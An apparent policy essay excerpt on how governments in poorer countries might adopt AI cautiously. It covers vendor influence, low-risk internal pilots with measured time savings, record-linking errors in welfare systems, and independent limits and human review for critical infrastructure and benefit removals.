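The case for adopting AI early is strongest where people have no alternative, as at a clinic without a doctor. A health ministry can also learn from using a tool. But Stewart and colleagues warn that early adopters suffer from poor installations and immature products. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in encouraging haste. Chowdhury and Das report that a Google paper recommending cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to developing it.

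The IGC essay recommends starting with low-risk work inside government, such as summarising files, searching guidance and extracting data from forms. Officials would measure the time saved against their current method, publish the result and stop if the gain was small. They would need to measure it because people judge their own productivity badly. In a trial the essay cites, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Current tools are much better than those in the trial, but an agency would still need to time the work.

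Internal uses can still be risky. The IGC essay includes linking records among its examples, but Telangana's welfare system does this, and a family there can lose its food ration because of a wrong match. The same software would be far safer if officials used it only to find duplicate entries and checked each one before changing anyone's benefits. Starting with internal uses also does little for patients in the meantime, and learning to check summaries does not teach staff to check medical advice.

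A government could justifiably prohibit AI from switching power lines or dosing water without fixed limits that work independently of the AI, and from removing anyone from a welfare list before an official has reviewed the case. An inspector with no knowledge of AI could check that a pump has a limiter or that a file has a signature. These prohibitions would block some systems that work well, so the government should state what evidence would lead it to lift them, such as a published error rate from a local test.

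A system already in use is harder to halt if the staff who once did the work have left. A welfare agency may then have to keep making existing payments, stop the software from removing anyone from the rolls, and hire caseworkers before switching it off.
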